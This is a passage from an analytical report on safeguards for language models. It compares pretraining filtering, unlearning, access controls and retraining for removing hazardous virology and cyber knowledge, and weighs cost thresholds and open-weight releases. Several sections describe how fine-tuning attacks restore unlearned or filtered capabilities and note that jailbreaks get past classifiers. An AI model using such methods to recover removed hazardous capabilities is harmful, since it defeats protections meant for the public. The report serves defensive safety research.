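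For a narrow domain such as dual-use virology, a closed-weight developer has good reason to use both pretraining filtering and access controls, because filtering adds only about 1% to the compute of a training run the developer already plans. For medicine, controlling access looks better than removal, because most people who ask about medicine have harmless reasons and a classifier can judge each request separately.

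### Giving the knowledge back to trusted users

O'Brien and colleagues suggest a way to filter a closed model's training data while keeping the removed knowledge available to trusted users. The developer would store the removed material in a searchable database, and the model would look up relevant passages only when answering those users. For other users, the model would have no access to the database and would lack the knowledge in its weights.

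The main evidence that this would work is the test in which the filtered models had a single abstract in the prompt. In their summary of the work, O'Brien and colleagues compare this to a search that always finds the right text and nothing misleading. A virologist's real questions may require combining dozens of papers, some of which disagree. Even in this easy test, the filtered models did slightly worse than the unfiltered one. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model may do best with knowledge in both its weights and its prompt.

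The database would be little use to a model that also had circuit breaking, so the developer would have to run a second version without circuit breaking for trusted users. The database would also be a security risk, because it would contain the very documents an attacker needs for fine-tuning. As a precaution, O'Brien and colleagues did not release the documents they had filtered out.

The alternative is a second model with the missing material trained back in, as Rathi and Radford propose. It would probably understand the subject better than a model that has to look everything up in a database. A database is easier to update, and the developer can withdraw one user's access to part of it without changing the model. Nobody appears to have compared the two approaches on the work of practising scientists.

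### Open weights

An open-weight developer has the same choices as a closed one until release. After that, it cannot add a classifier, correct a filter or withdraw the model. The UK AI Security Institute calls the result in cybersecurity "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The institute had earlier estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025.

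Kimi K3 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. British and American government evaluators found that its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports. The American closed models in the comparison were more capable, but the evaluators had switched off safeguards that are on in the public versions. An open-weight developer cannot count on such safeguards and depends more on what is in the weights, so it has more to gain from filtering than a closed-weight developer does.

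A developer could also decline to publish its most capable model. Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open in October 2026 but wants to keep a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, proprietary (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). Withholding the weights protects against fine-tuning more reliably than any removal method, as long as nobody steals them, but it gives up the benefits of open release.

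### Moonshot's cyber filter

Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is the most informative recent example of a large open-weight developer removing a domain. The company said it removed cyber-related data from the training corpus and the reinforcement-learning tasks but kept general coding, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Moonshot released the weights in early November 2026.

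Moonshot measured the effect with an internal test that uses recently disclosed vulnerabilities in software such as the Linux kernel (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The model receives the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and has to make the program run code that the model chooses. A version trained with the data left in solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released model solved 81.0%. The failure rate therefore doubled, from 9.5% to 19.0%, but the released model could still write working exploits for about four in five tasks.

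One likely reason for the small effect is that Moonshot filtered late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of K3. According to Maier, the company removed security data from reinforcement learning and from mid-training, a stage between main pretraining and post-training. What K3 had learned about security before then presumably stayed in the weights. In small models, Rathi and Radford also found late filtering much less effective than early filtering.

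Hacking also overlaps heavily with skills that Moonshot wanted to keep. A programmer who can find and fix a memory error has many of the skills needed to exploit one. Because the test supplies the source code and a hint, it measures what a model can do with information in its prompt, where filtering is weakest. A quiz on security facts might have shown a larger drop. Moonshot's result is therefore weak evidence about what a well-filtered model would know about virology, but it suggests that a developer cannot remove a skill by deleting the documents that mention it by name.

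Moonshot set itself a relative standard. It does not want its open weights to push the overall limit of cyber capability, and says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. The scores it published, as given in ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, are consistent with this:

| Model | ExploitBench | ExploitGym | Moonshot's internal test |
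|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100 | 42.4 | Not given |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.0 | 34.5 | Not given |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.0 | 30.4 | Not given |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 74.7 | 20.7 | 81.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4 | 15.0 | 57.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Not given | Not given | 85.7 |

What a release adds to an attacker's options depends more on the models he can already download than on closed models. Developers of closed models can block hacking requests and close accounts, so a criminal may get less help from a stronger closed model than from a weaker one on his own machines. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, from another Chinese developer known for open weights, scored higher than K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's own test. One developer's filter protects very little if people can download a comparable model that still has the knowledge.

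Outsiders can now test the released model, but they would also need the unfiltered version to check the filter's effect. Moonshot's comparison also does not cover fine-tuning, which is the main threat to a model with public weights.

### What developers disclose

Several large developers say they filter hazardous data, but few explain how. O'Brien and colleagues list documents in which OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic mention filtering harmful content before pretraining. As of August 2025, none of these documents gave precise details of what the developer had removed, how, how much, or with what effect.

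OpenAI's model card for its open-weight model is slightly more specific. According to Fortune, the company reused the pretraining filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear content that it had built for GPT-4o, a closed model. So OpenAI evidently thought filtering was worthwhile even for a model whose access it could control. But outsiders can't judge from the model card's statement whether the filter suited an open release.

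Anthropic has published more about its method and results. But Chen and colleagues report an experiment, not what goes into the company's products.

Meta's statements leave it unclear how much of Muse Spark Open's protection comes from its training data. Meta's account of how it builds and tests advanced models lists data filtering as the first stage of protection. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), which announces the open-weight version, does not mention filtering. It says the model received additional safety post-training because open weights carry their own risks, and that it met the release thresholds in Meta's safety framework. Post-training is the protection that fine-tuning most easily undoes, and the announcement recommends software for tuning the model further. The model may well have been trained on filtered data too, but someone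 deciding whether to build on it would need to know whether it was.

Moonshot disclosed less about its method than Anthropic did, but it reported the method's effect on a model it was about to release. Maier suggests asking other developers for the same comparison. That would help, but a useful disclosure would also include the share of text removed and the scores after a fine-tuning attack. Everyone who builds on a model depends on its developer for this information, because only the developer can train the unfiltered version for comparison.

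### Starting from someone else's weights

A company that downloads a model rarely gets the training corpus or intermediate checkpoints needed to retrain it. According to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, Moonshot published K3's weights, code and training infrastructure, but only a description of how it collected the training data. Without the corpus or checkpoints, a company's main options are to apply unlearning to the finished model and to filter any data it adds. The exceptions are research models such as Pythia and OLMo, whose developers publish the corpus and the checkpoints.

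Even unlearning requires a lot of hardware when the model is large. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, and ITHome reports that its weights take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when compressed to four bits per parameter. A small company may be unable to run unlearning on such a model, even if it takes a tiny share of the compute used for pretraining. The hardware requirement also slows down attackers, although they can rent the machines or choose a smaller model.

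Unlearning makes more sense for this company than its poor tamper resistance suggests. Suppose the company runs a customer-service assistant on its own servers and wants the assistant to know nothing about weapons. Its users can send prompts but cannot fine-tune the model, and an attacker who wants to fine-tune can download the original model instead. The company therefore needs a method that withstands prompts, and several unlearning methods did so fairly well in Che and colleagues' tests. It should unlearn after its own fine-tuning, or test again afterwards, because fine-tuning even on harmless text can bring the knowledge back.

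If the company publishes its modified weights as a safer version, tamper resistance starts to matter to anyone who relies on that claim. The original weights remain available, though, so the release does little to limit misuse overall.

A company with only API access can't directly change the model's weights. Some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model on their own examples, but methods such as RMU need access to the model's activations and a special training objective. The company can still put its own classifiers around the model, withhold web search, or restrict the assistant to a few tasks. It can also switch to a provider that offers a filtered model, if one discloses enough about its filter for the company to make an informed choice.

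A small laboratory with the means to distil could also download a capable model, unlearn the target domain and train a smaller student on the model's outputs, without the original corpus. But its budget may be too small to restore the student's general ability, as happened in Lee and colleagues' test on Gemma-2-2B. A laboratory that wants only a small, specialised model might do better with a fresh student, because the student would need to reproduce less of the original model's ability.

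A laboratory that reaches the teacher only through an API cannot apply unlearning to it and has to filter its answers instead. In experiments on subliminal learning, some traits have passed from teacher to student despite such filters. The safest course is to query the teacher only on subjects far from the target. If the target is virology, this is easy for a student that will summarise contracts but much harder for one that needs knowledge of biology.

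### Licences and legal orders

A licence can forbid an option that is technically possible. Meta's licence for Llama 3, from April 2024, prohibited using the model's output to improve any other large language model except Llama 3 and its derivatives. A laboratory that distilled an unlearned Llama 3 into its own network could have broken that rule. Three months later, Meta dropped the prohibition in its licence for Llama 3.1 and instead required developers who distributed the new model to put "Llama" at the start of its name.

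K3.1 Pro's licence permits use, modification, fine-tuning and redistribution, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. A company that sells the model as a service and bills more than $20 million a year needs a separate agreement, and very large products must display the model's name. The licence therefore allows a small company to remove another domain and publish the result, but it also allows someone else to train the missing security data back in.

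A developer that trains on another model's answers has a second source of target knowledge, which a filter that scans only web pages would miss. Michael Kratsios, a US science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable model, according to The Decoder.

Governments may start to require the removal of some capabilities. The Indian Express reports that in October 2026 China proposed export controls that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that help find software vulnerabilities. The draft was still open for comment. If the final rules covered published weights, Chinese open-weight developers would have a legal reason to remove offensive hacking from their models. A rule about capabilities would also be harder to satisfy than one about data, because most of the capability remained after Moonshot removed the data.

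Regulators can also order a company to delete a whole model because of the data used to train it. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, to delete the facial-recognition models and algorithms it had developed with its users' photos and videos. Unlearning the data, however completely, would not satisfy an order like that, because the company must delete the model itself. The company can train again on data it holds lawfully, and a checkpoint from before the unlawful data entered training might also be acceptable. Distilling a student from the forbidden model would be much riskier, since a regulator could reasonably regard the student as another product of the same data.

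## At what target size does unlearning stop being the better option?

No published experiment gives a target size at which unlearning stops being the better option for a language model. In theory, unlearning loses its advantage over retraining as the target's share of the data grows, but the proofs cover only much simpler models. In experiments on language models, fine-tuning quickly undid most unlearning, whether the target was large or small. The threat of fine-tuning therefore matters more than target size for models with open weights. For a closed model, the choice depends mostly on how much unlearning damages the knowledge the developer wants to keep.

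### How much data can a model unlearn?

Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021), in *Remember What You Want to Forget*, define deletion capacity as the largest number of training examples a method can unlearn before the model becomes noticeably worse on new data. Suppose a model trains on $n$ examples and an adversary then chooses a set $U$ of up to $m$ examples to delete. Let $w_U$ be the weights after unlearning, $F(w_U)$ their average loss on new data and $F^*$ the lowest loss any weights could reach. The capacity is

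$$\max\Big\{ m : \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{|U| \le m} F(w_U) - F^*\Big] \le 0.01 \Big\}.$$

The limit of 0.01 is an arbitrary small constant. The method must also meet the privacy standard described earlier, with small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$.

A coin-flip example shows why the capacity is limited. Suppose a model estimates how often a fair coin lands heads from 1,000 flips, 500 of them heads. If the adversary deletes 166 heads, perfect retraining gives an estimate of 334/834, or about 0.40. The squared error is then just under the limit of 0.01, and deleting one more head pushes it over. The capacity is therefore about 17% of the data, and a better algorithm can't raise it much, because the remaining data are misleading.

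For more complex models, Sekhari and colleagues correct the trained weights $\hat w$ in a single step:

$$\bar w = \hat w + \frac{1}{n-m}\,\hat H^{-1} \sum_{z \in U} \nabla f(\hat w, z).$$

Here $f$ is the loss on one example and $\hat H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on the remaining data. The method then adds random noise to hide the small error that the correction leaves. For a model with $d$ parameters, the method's capacity is at least proportional to $n/d^{1/4}$.

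An alternative is to train with differential privacy from the start, which limits the influence of every example so that the model needs no correction later. This gives a capacity proportional to $n/\sqrt{d}$, and *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* (Huang and Canonne, 2023) closed the remaining gap between the upper and lower bounds for such methods. *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* (Allouah, Kazdan and colleagues, 2024) presents a method whose capacity does not shrink with $d$ and is proportional to $n\sqrt{\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is the permitted error.

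If we ignore the unknown constants, these formulas give capacities of 0.001%, 0.35% and 10% of the data for O'Brien and colleagues' models, which have 6.86 billion parameters. The spread shows that the formulas are a poor guide to a language model's capacity. They assume a convex loss, which is shaped like a bowl, so any path downhill leads to the bottom. A neural network's loss is not convex, and Sekhari and colleagues leave such losses to future work. Their correction would also need a matrix with about $4.7 \times 10^{19}$ entries for a model of this size.

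Deletion capacity is also the wrong measure for removing a domain, because it is based on the model's performance on the same mix of data as before the deletion. If a developer removes medicine, worse performance on medical text counts as damage, even though the developer intended it.

### When does unlearning cost as much as retraining?

*When to Forget?* (Van Waerebeke, Lorenzi and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by measuring error only on the data to be kept. It compares the number of training steps needed to reach the same error by unlearning, $T_U$, and by retraining from scratch, $T_R$.

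Their result depends on how far the weights have to move. Let $r$ be the target's share of the training data. The original weights $\theta^*$ minimise the loss on all the data, so at that point the pulls of the two parts cancel:

$$(1-r)\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta^*) = -r\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta^*).$$

Suppose that no example's gradient is longer than $L$ and that the bowl's curvature is at least $\mu$ everywhere. The distance to the best weights for the retained data, $\theta_r^*$, then has a limit:

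$$\lVert \theta^* - \theta_r^* \rVert \le \frac{1}{\mu}\,\lVert \nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta^*) \rVert \le \frac{r}{1-r}\cdot\frac{L}{\mu}.$$

A model that has to forget a small share of its data therefore starts close to where it needs to end up. Van Waerebeke and colleagues find three regimes, which depend on $r$, the permitted error $e$ and $\kappa$, a measure of how strict the privacy guarantee is.

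| Regime | When it applies | Cost of unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Large permitted error and a weak guarantee | No training steps, because adding noise is enough |
| Efficient | Between the other two | A small fraction of retraining |
| Inefficient | Very small permitted error or a very strict guarantee | At least a fixed fraction of retraining, however long retraining takes |

For a simple method that adds noise and then trains on the retained data, the ratio of costs is at most proportional to

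$$\Big(\frac{r}{1-r}\Big)^2 \big(1 + d\kappa^2\big)\,\frac{e_0}{e},$$

where $e_0$ is the error at which even an untrained model would pass. The squared term is about 0.0001 for a target that makes up 1% of the data, 0.008 for 8.42% and 1 for half. So the bound rises about 10,000-fold between 1% and half. At half it is above 1 even before counting the constant, so it no longer guarantees any saving.

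The formula still gives no usable threshold for a language model. Van Waerebeke and colleagues estimate that, under ordinary conditions, the method can efficiently remove up to about $\sqrt{n/d}$ examples, where $n$ is the number of training examples and $d$ is the number of parameters. For O'Brien and colleagues' model, with 410 million documents and 6.86 billion parameters, the limit is about a quarter of one document. The estimate suits models trained on far more examples than they have parameters.

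The proofs also assume strongly convex losses, a model trained to its optimal weights and an unlearning method that never sees the forget data. Van Waerebeke and colleagues ran their experiments on linear models, fixed the target at 1% of the data and varied only the permitted error and the guarantee.

In a follow-up, *Variance-Reduced (ε, δ)-Unlearning using Forget Set Gradients*, Van Waerebeke, Lorenzi and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption about forget data and also use gradients from the examples to be removed. The bound still grows with the square of $r/(1-r)$, but unlearning no longer loses its advantage as the permitted error shrinks. They tested forget shares from 0.1% to 10% on a simple classifier of handwritten digits, giving every method the same compute. Their method led by a factor of close to 100 at 0.1%, and the lead narrowed as the share grew. They call shares of 10% or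 more "a less compelling regime" for unlearning and suggest that developers may prefer to retrain.

That 10% is the closest to a published threshold, but it applies to random digits. A domain differs systematically from the rest of the data, which can make unlearning much harder. Allouah and colleagues prove that a single unusual example can make unlearning slower than retraining. Suppose the model is the average of $n$ numbers. An example at a distance of $n\Delta$ from the average of the others moves the model by $\Delta$, and an adversary can make $\Delta$ arbitrarily large. Van Waerebeke and colleagues exclude this case by capping every gradient at $L$.

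Allouah and colleagues avoid the problem by changing the original training. For each weight, training ignores the largest and smallest gradient values, so unusual examples have little effect. The guarantee covers at most a third of the data. In a language model, this would probably also stop the model from learning much about any rare subject, including ones the developer wants to keep.

Even a small target can be hard to remove without the training data. In *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) study methods that receive only the trained model and the examples to forget. They show that different datasets can produce the same model but require different models after the same deletion. For example, the sets 1, 5, 6 and 4, 5, 6 both have a median of 5. Deleting 6 changes the medians to 3 and 4.5, but someone who knows only the old median and the deleted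 number cannot tell which new median is right. A company that downloads a model without its training data is in a similar position, however few records it wants to remove.

### The sizes tested in language models

The experiments on language models cover targets from about 1% of the training tokens to half of them, as well as small sets of facts. The table lists the experiments from the largest target share to the smallest. Where a study reports only how much its filter removed, the true target is smaller.

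| Target and study | Share | Count | Breadth | Parameters | Outcome under fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean, Lee and colleagues | 50% of tokens | 1 billion tokens | A language | 100 million | Ordinary unlearning quickly undone; UNDO at its strongest matched filtering |
| Medicine, Glarou and Jaggi | 20% of tokens removed | About 4 billion tokens | A profession's knowledge | 1.03 billion | RMU on a filtered model took 1.5 times as many tokens to undo as filtering alone; DETER took 20 times |
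| Medicine, Rathi and Radford | 18% of documents | Not given | A profession's knowledge | 1.8 billion | Document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens to undo as RMU; token removal took 13 times |
| Multiplication and division, Lee and colleagues | About 12% of the corpus | Not given | Two skills | 300 million | Ordinary unlearning quickly undone; UNDO at its strongest matched filtering |
| Biological threats, O'Brien and colleagues | 8.42% of documents removed | 34.5 million documents | Several specialised topics | 6.9 billion | Circuit breaking failed early; filtering partly held after 305 million tokens |
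| Biology, Shilov and colleagues | 3.7% of tokens | 137 million tokens | A science | 254 million | RMU took 13 million tokens to undo; filtering took 85 million |
| Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, Roland and colleagues | About 1% of tokens in total | Not given | Four fields | 800 million | Entropy maximisation mostly undone; removable modules held about as well as filtering |
| Dates and hazardous facts, Deeb and Roger | Unknown | Hundreds of facts | Separate facts | 8 billion | At least 88% of accuracy returned; no filtered model for comparison |

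The table shows no target size at which unlearning goes from better than filtering to worse. Ordinary unlearning was easy to undo for both the smallest and the largest targets, and filtering was harder to undo in every direct comparison.

The size of filtering's lead does not follow the size of the target either. Undoing the filter took 6.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU when biology was 3.7% of the tokens, but only 1.5 times as many when medicine appeared in 18% of the documents. The difference is more likely due to the two teams' different attack texts than to target size, since Rathi and Radford's models could lower their loss just by learning the style of PubMed papers.

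The model in the biological-threats experiment also had 69 times as many parameters as the one that learned Korean, and the longest attack on it used about 38 times as much text. The two experiments used different unlearning methods.

Rathi and Radford filtered between 3% and 50% of the tokens from the training data of otherwise identical models, but this doesn't test target size, because the target was always medicine and only the strictness of the filter changed. Maiwald and colleagues did vary the target size in their protein models, from 0.11% to 4.8% of entries, but they tested only filtering.

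### A rough rule for choosing

No source offers a formula for this choice. The following rule of thumb only puts the considerations in one place. A developer should retrain when

$$C_U + L + (p_U - p_R)H > \frac{C_R}{k}.$$

$C_U$ is the cost of unlearning and the tests that follow, and $L$ is the value of the extra collateral loss from unlearning compared with retraining. $p_U$ and $p_R$ are the chances that someone recovers the capability and does harm with it after unlearning and after retraining, and $H$ is the cost of that harm. $C_R$ is the cost of retraining, and $k$ is the number of removals that one training run serves. The value of the target domain does not appear because it is lost either way.

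Size enters mainly through $L$, since larger forget sets tend to do more damage to the rest of the model. The cost of retraining hardly depends on what the developer leaves out. The threshold is therefore the size at which

$$L = \frac{C_R}{k} - C_U - (p_U - p_R)H.$$

If the right-hand side is negative, the developer should retrain no matter how small the target is. This happens when the extra risk of harm alone outweighs the cost of a training run.

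### A few hundred records behind an API

Suppose a company discovers 300 patient records in the training data of a closed model that cost $2.75 million to train, the figure given for Olmo 3. In a corpus the size of O'Brien and colleagues', that is fewer than one document in a million. The computing for unlearning costs almost nothing, but suppose staff time and testing cost $30,000 and the slight loss of quality costs $40,000. Users cannot fine-tune the model, so unlearning might raise the chance of a leak by only one percentage point compared with retraining. If a leak would cost $1 million, the expected cost of that added risk is $10,000.

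The left-hand side is then $80,000, so retraining would make sense only if one run served at least 35 such removals. A developer could collect requests until it had 35, but the people in the first records would have to wait. It would be better to unlearn the records now and also delete them from the corpus for the next planned model.

If the other figures stay the same, retraining solely for this removal becomes worthwhile once the collateral loss costs about $2.7 million, which is a little over 5% of a year's revenue for a model that earns $50 million a year. No experiment shows what target size would do that much damage.

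The answer changes if the law requires proof that the records have no influence, because no current method for language models can give that proof without retraining. It may also change if the company starts offering fine-tuning through the API. Even without fine-tuning, the records could leak. Rathi and Radford point out that low-effort jailbreaks also get past the classifiers that companies put around closed models.

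### A hazardous field in an open-weight model

Now suppose the developer of an equally expensive model plans to publish the weights and wants to remove dual-use virology. Anyone can fine-tune the model, so $p_U$ is close to the risk with no removal at all. Let a serious misuse cost $10 billion. Ignoring the other two terms, which would only strengthen the case for retraining, the developer should retrain if

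$$p_U - p_R > \frac{2.75 \times 10^{6}}{10^{10}} \approx \frac{1}{3{,}600}.$$

If the developer has not started training, filtering adds only about 1.2%, or $33,000, to the cost. The required reduction in risk is then about one in 300,000.

These thresholds are low, but filtering might still not meet them if an attacker can undo it for less than $100, as Maiwald and colleagues estimate, or can download a comparable unfiltered model. The case for retraining is strongest when the model would be the most capable open-weight model and the filtered-out text is hard to find.

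This calculation does not include the size of the target. The same inequality would apply if the developer were removing knowledge of a single virus, although $H$ would probably be lower.

### Does size matter more than fine-tuning?

The theoretical work makes size decisive because its definition of unlearning already rules out the threat of fine-tuning. Let $B$ be the set of weights from which a particular attack succeeds. With $\Theta'$ for the unlearned model and $\Theta_R$ for the retrained one, the privacy standard implies

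$$\Pr[\Theta' \in B] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\Theta_R \in B] + \delta.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and $\delta$ is negligible, an attack that works on 10% of retrained models works on at most about 11% of unlearned ones. The developer then only has to compare cost and accuracy, which both depend on the target's share of the training data. The unlearning methods tested on large language models give no such guarantee, so the developer has to consider attacks before comparing cost and accuracy.

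Unlearning can fail even when the target is small. Deeb and Roger targeted only hundreds of facts, and most of the knowledge returned. Filtering could still help with a small target, because a model that was never trained on the facts cannot reveal any that the attacker does not supply. But if the attacker already has every record, a filtered model may learn a few hundred of them almost as quickly as an unlearned one.

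Some evidence supports a threshold at very small sizes. In the CIR experiment, unlearning lasted if it stopped before noticeably harming the model, and a narrow enough target might be unlearned before that point. Deeb and Roger's greater success with unlearning random birthdays is little evidence about size, because the model had learned the birthdays in brief fine-tuning instead of pretraining.

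Even if attackers can't fine-tune the model, the target's share of the training data is a poor guide to how much unlearning will damage the model's other knowledge. Lee and colleagues made a model useless at Korean, which was half of its training text, with almost no harm to its English. Hazardous biology is a much smaller share of most corpora, but when Li and colleagues unlearned it, their model became much worse at ordinary virology. The target's overlap with the knowledge the developer wants to keep seems to matter more than its size. A developer should therefore ask first whether attackers can fine-tune the model, and then how large that overlap is.

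### An experiment that would settle it

A direct test would vary the target's breadth and its share of the training tokens separately and keep everything else the same. Researchers could use three breadths, such as one family of viruses, all of virology and all of medicine, and set each to 0.1%, 1% and 10% of the tokens. For each of the nine targets, they would train one model on the full corpus and one with the target replaced by other text. They would then apply several unlearning methods to the first model and compare all the models at equal loss on the text to be kept.

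Each model should be attacked in three ways: with prompts alone, by fine-tuning on part of the target and testing on the rest, and by fine-tuning on all of it. The tests should measure factual answers as well as loss, because the two can give very different results. If target size determines which method is better, filtering's lead should disappear for the smallest targets under every attack. If the answer depends instead on whether the attacker can fine-tune, filtering should lead for all nine targets under fine-tuning, and unlearning should be competitive when the attacker has only prompts.

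Training small models would be cheap. A model with about one billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter needs roughly $1.3 \times 10^{20}$ operations, which would cost about $170 at the rate O'Brien and colleagues paid. Training all 18 models three times would cost around $9,000, not counting the attacks. Training all 18 once at the size O'Brien and colleagues used would cost about $560,000.

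Assembling suitable data would be harder. At this scale, 10% of the corpus is two billion tokens, and there may not be that much text about one family of viruses. Repeating documents to fill the gap would make the core facts more frequent, which by itself makes them harder to unlearn. At 0.1%, a small model may learn so little virology that there is nothing to remove. The researchers would have to check what each unfiltered model knows before comparing ways to remove that knowledge.
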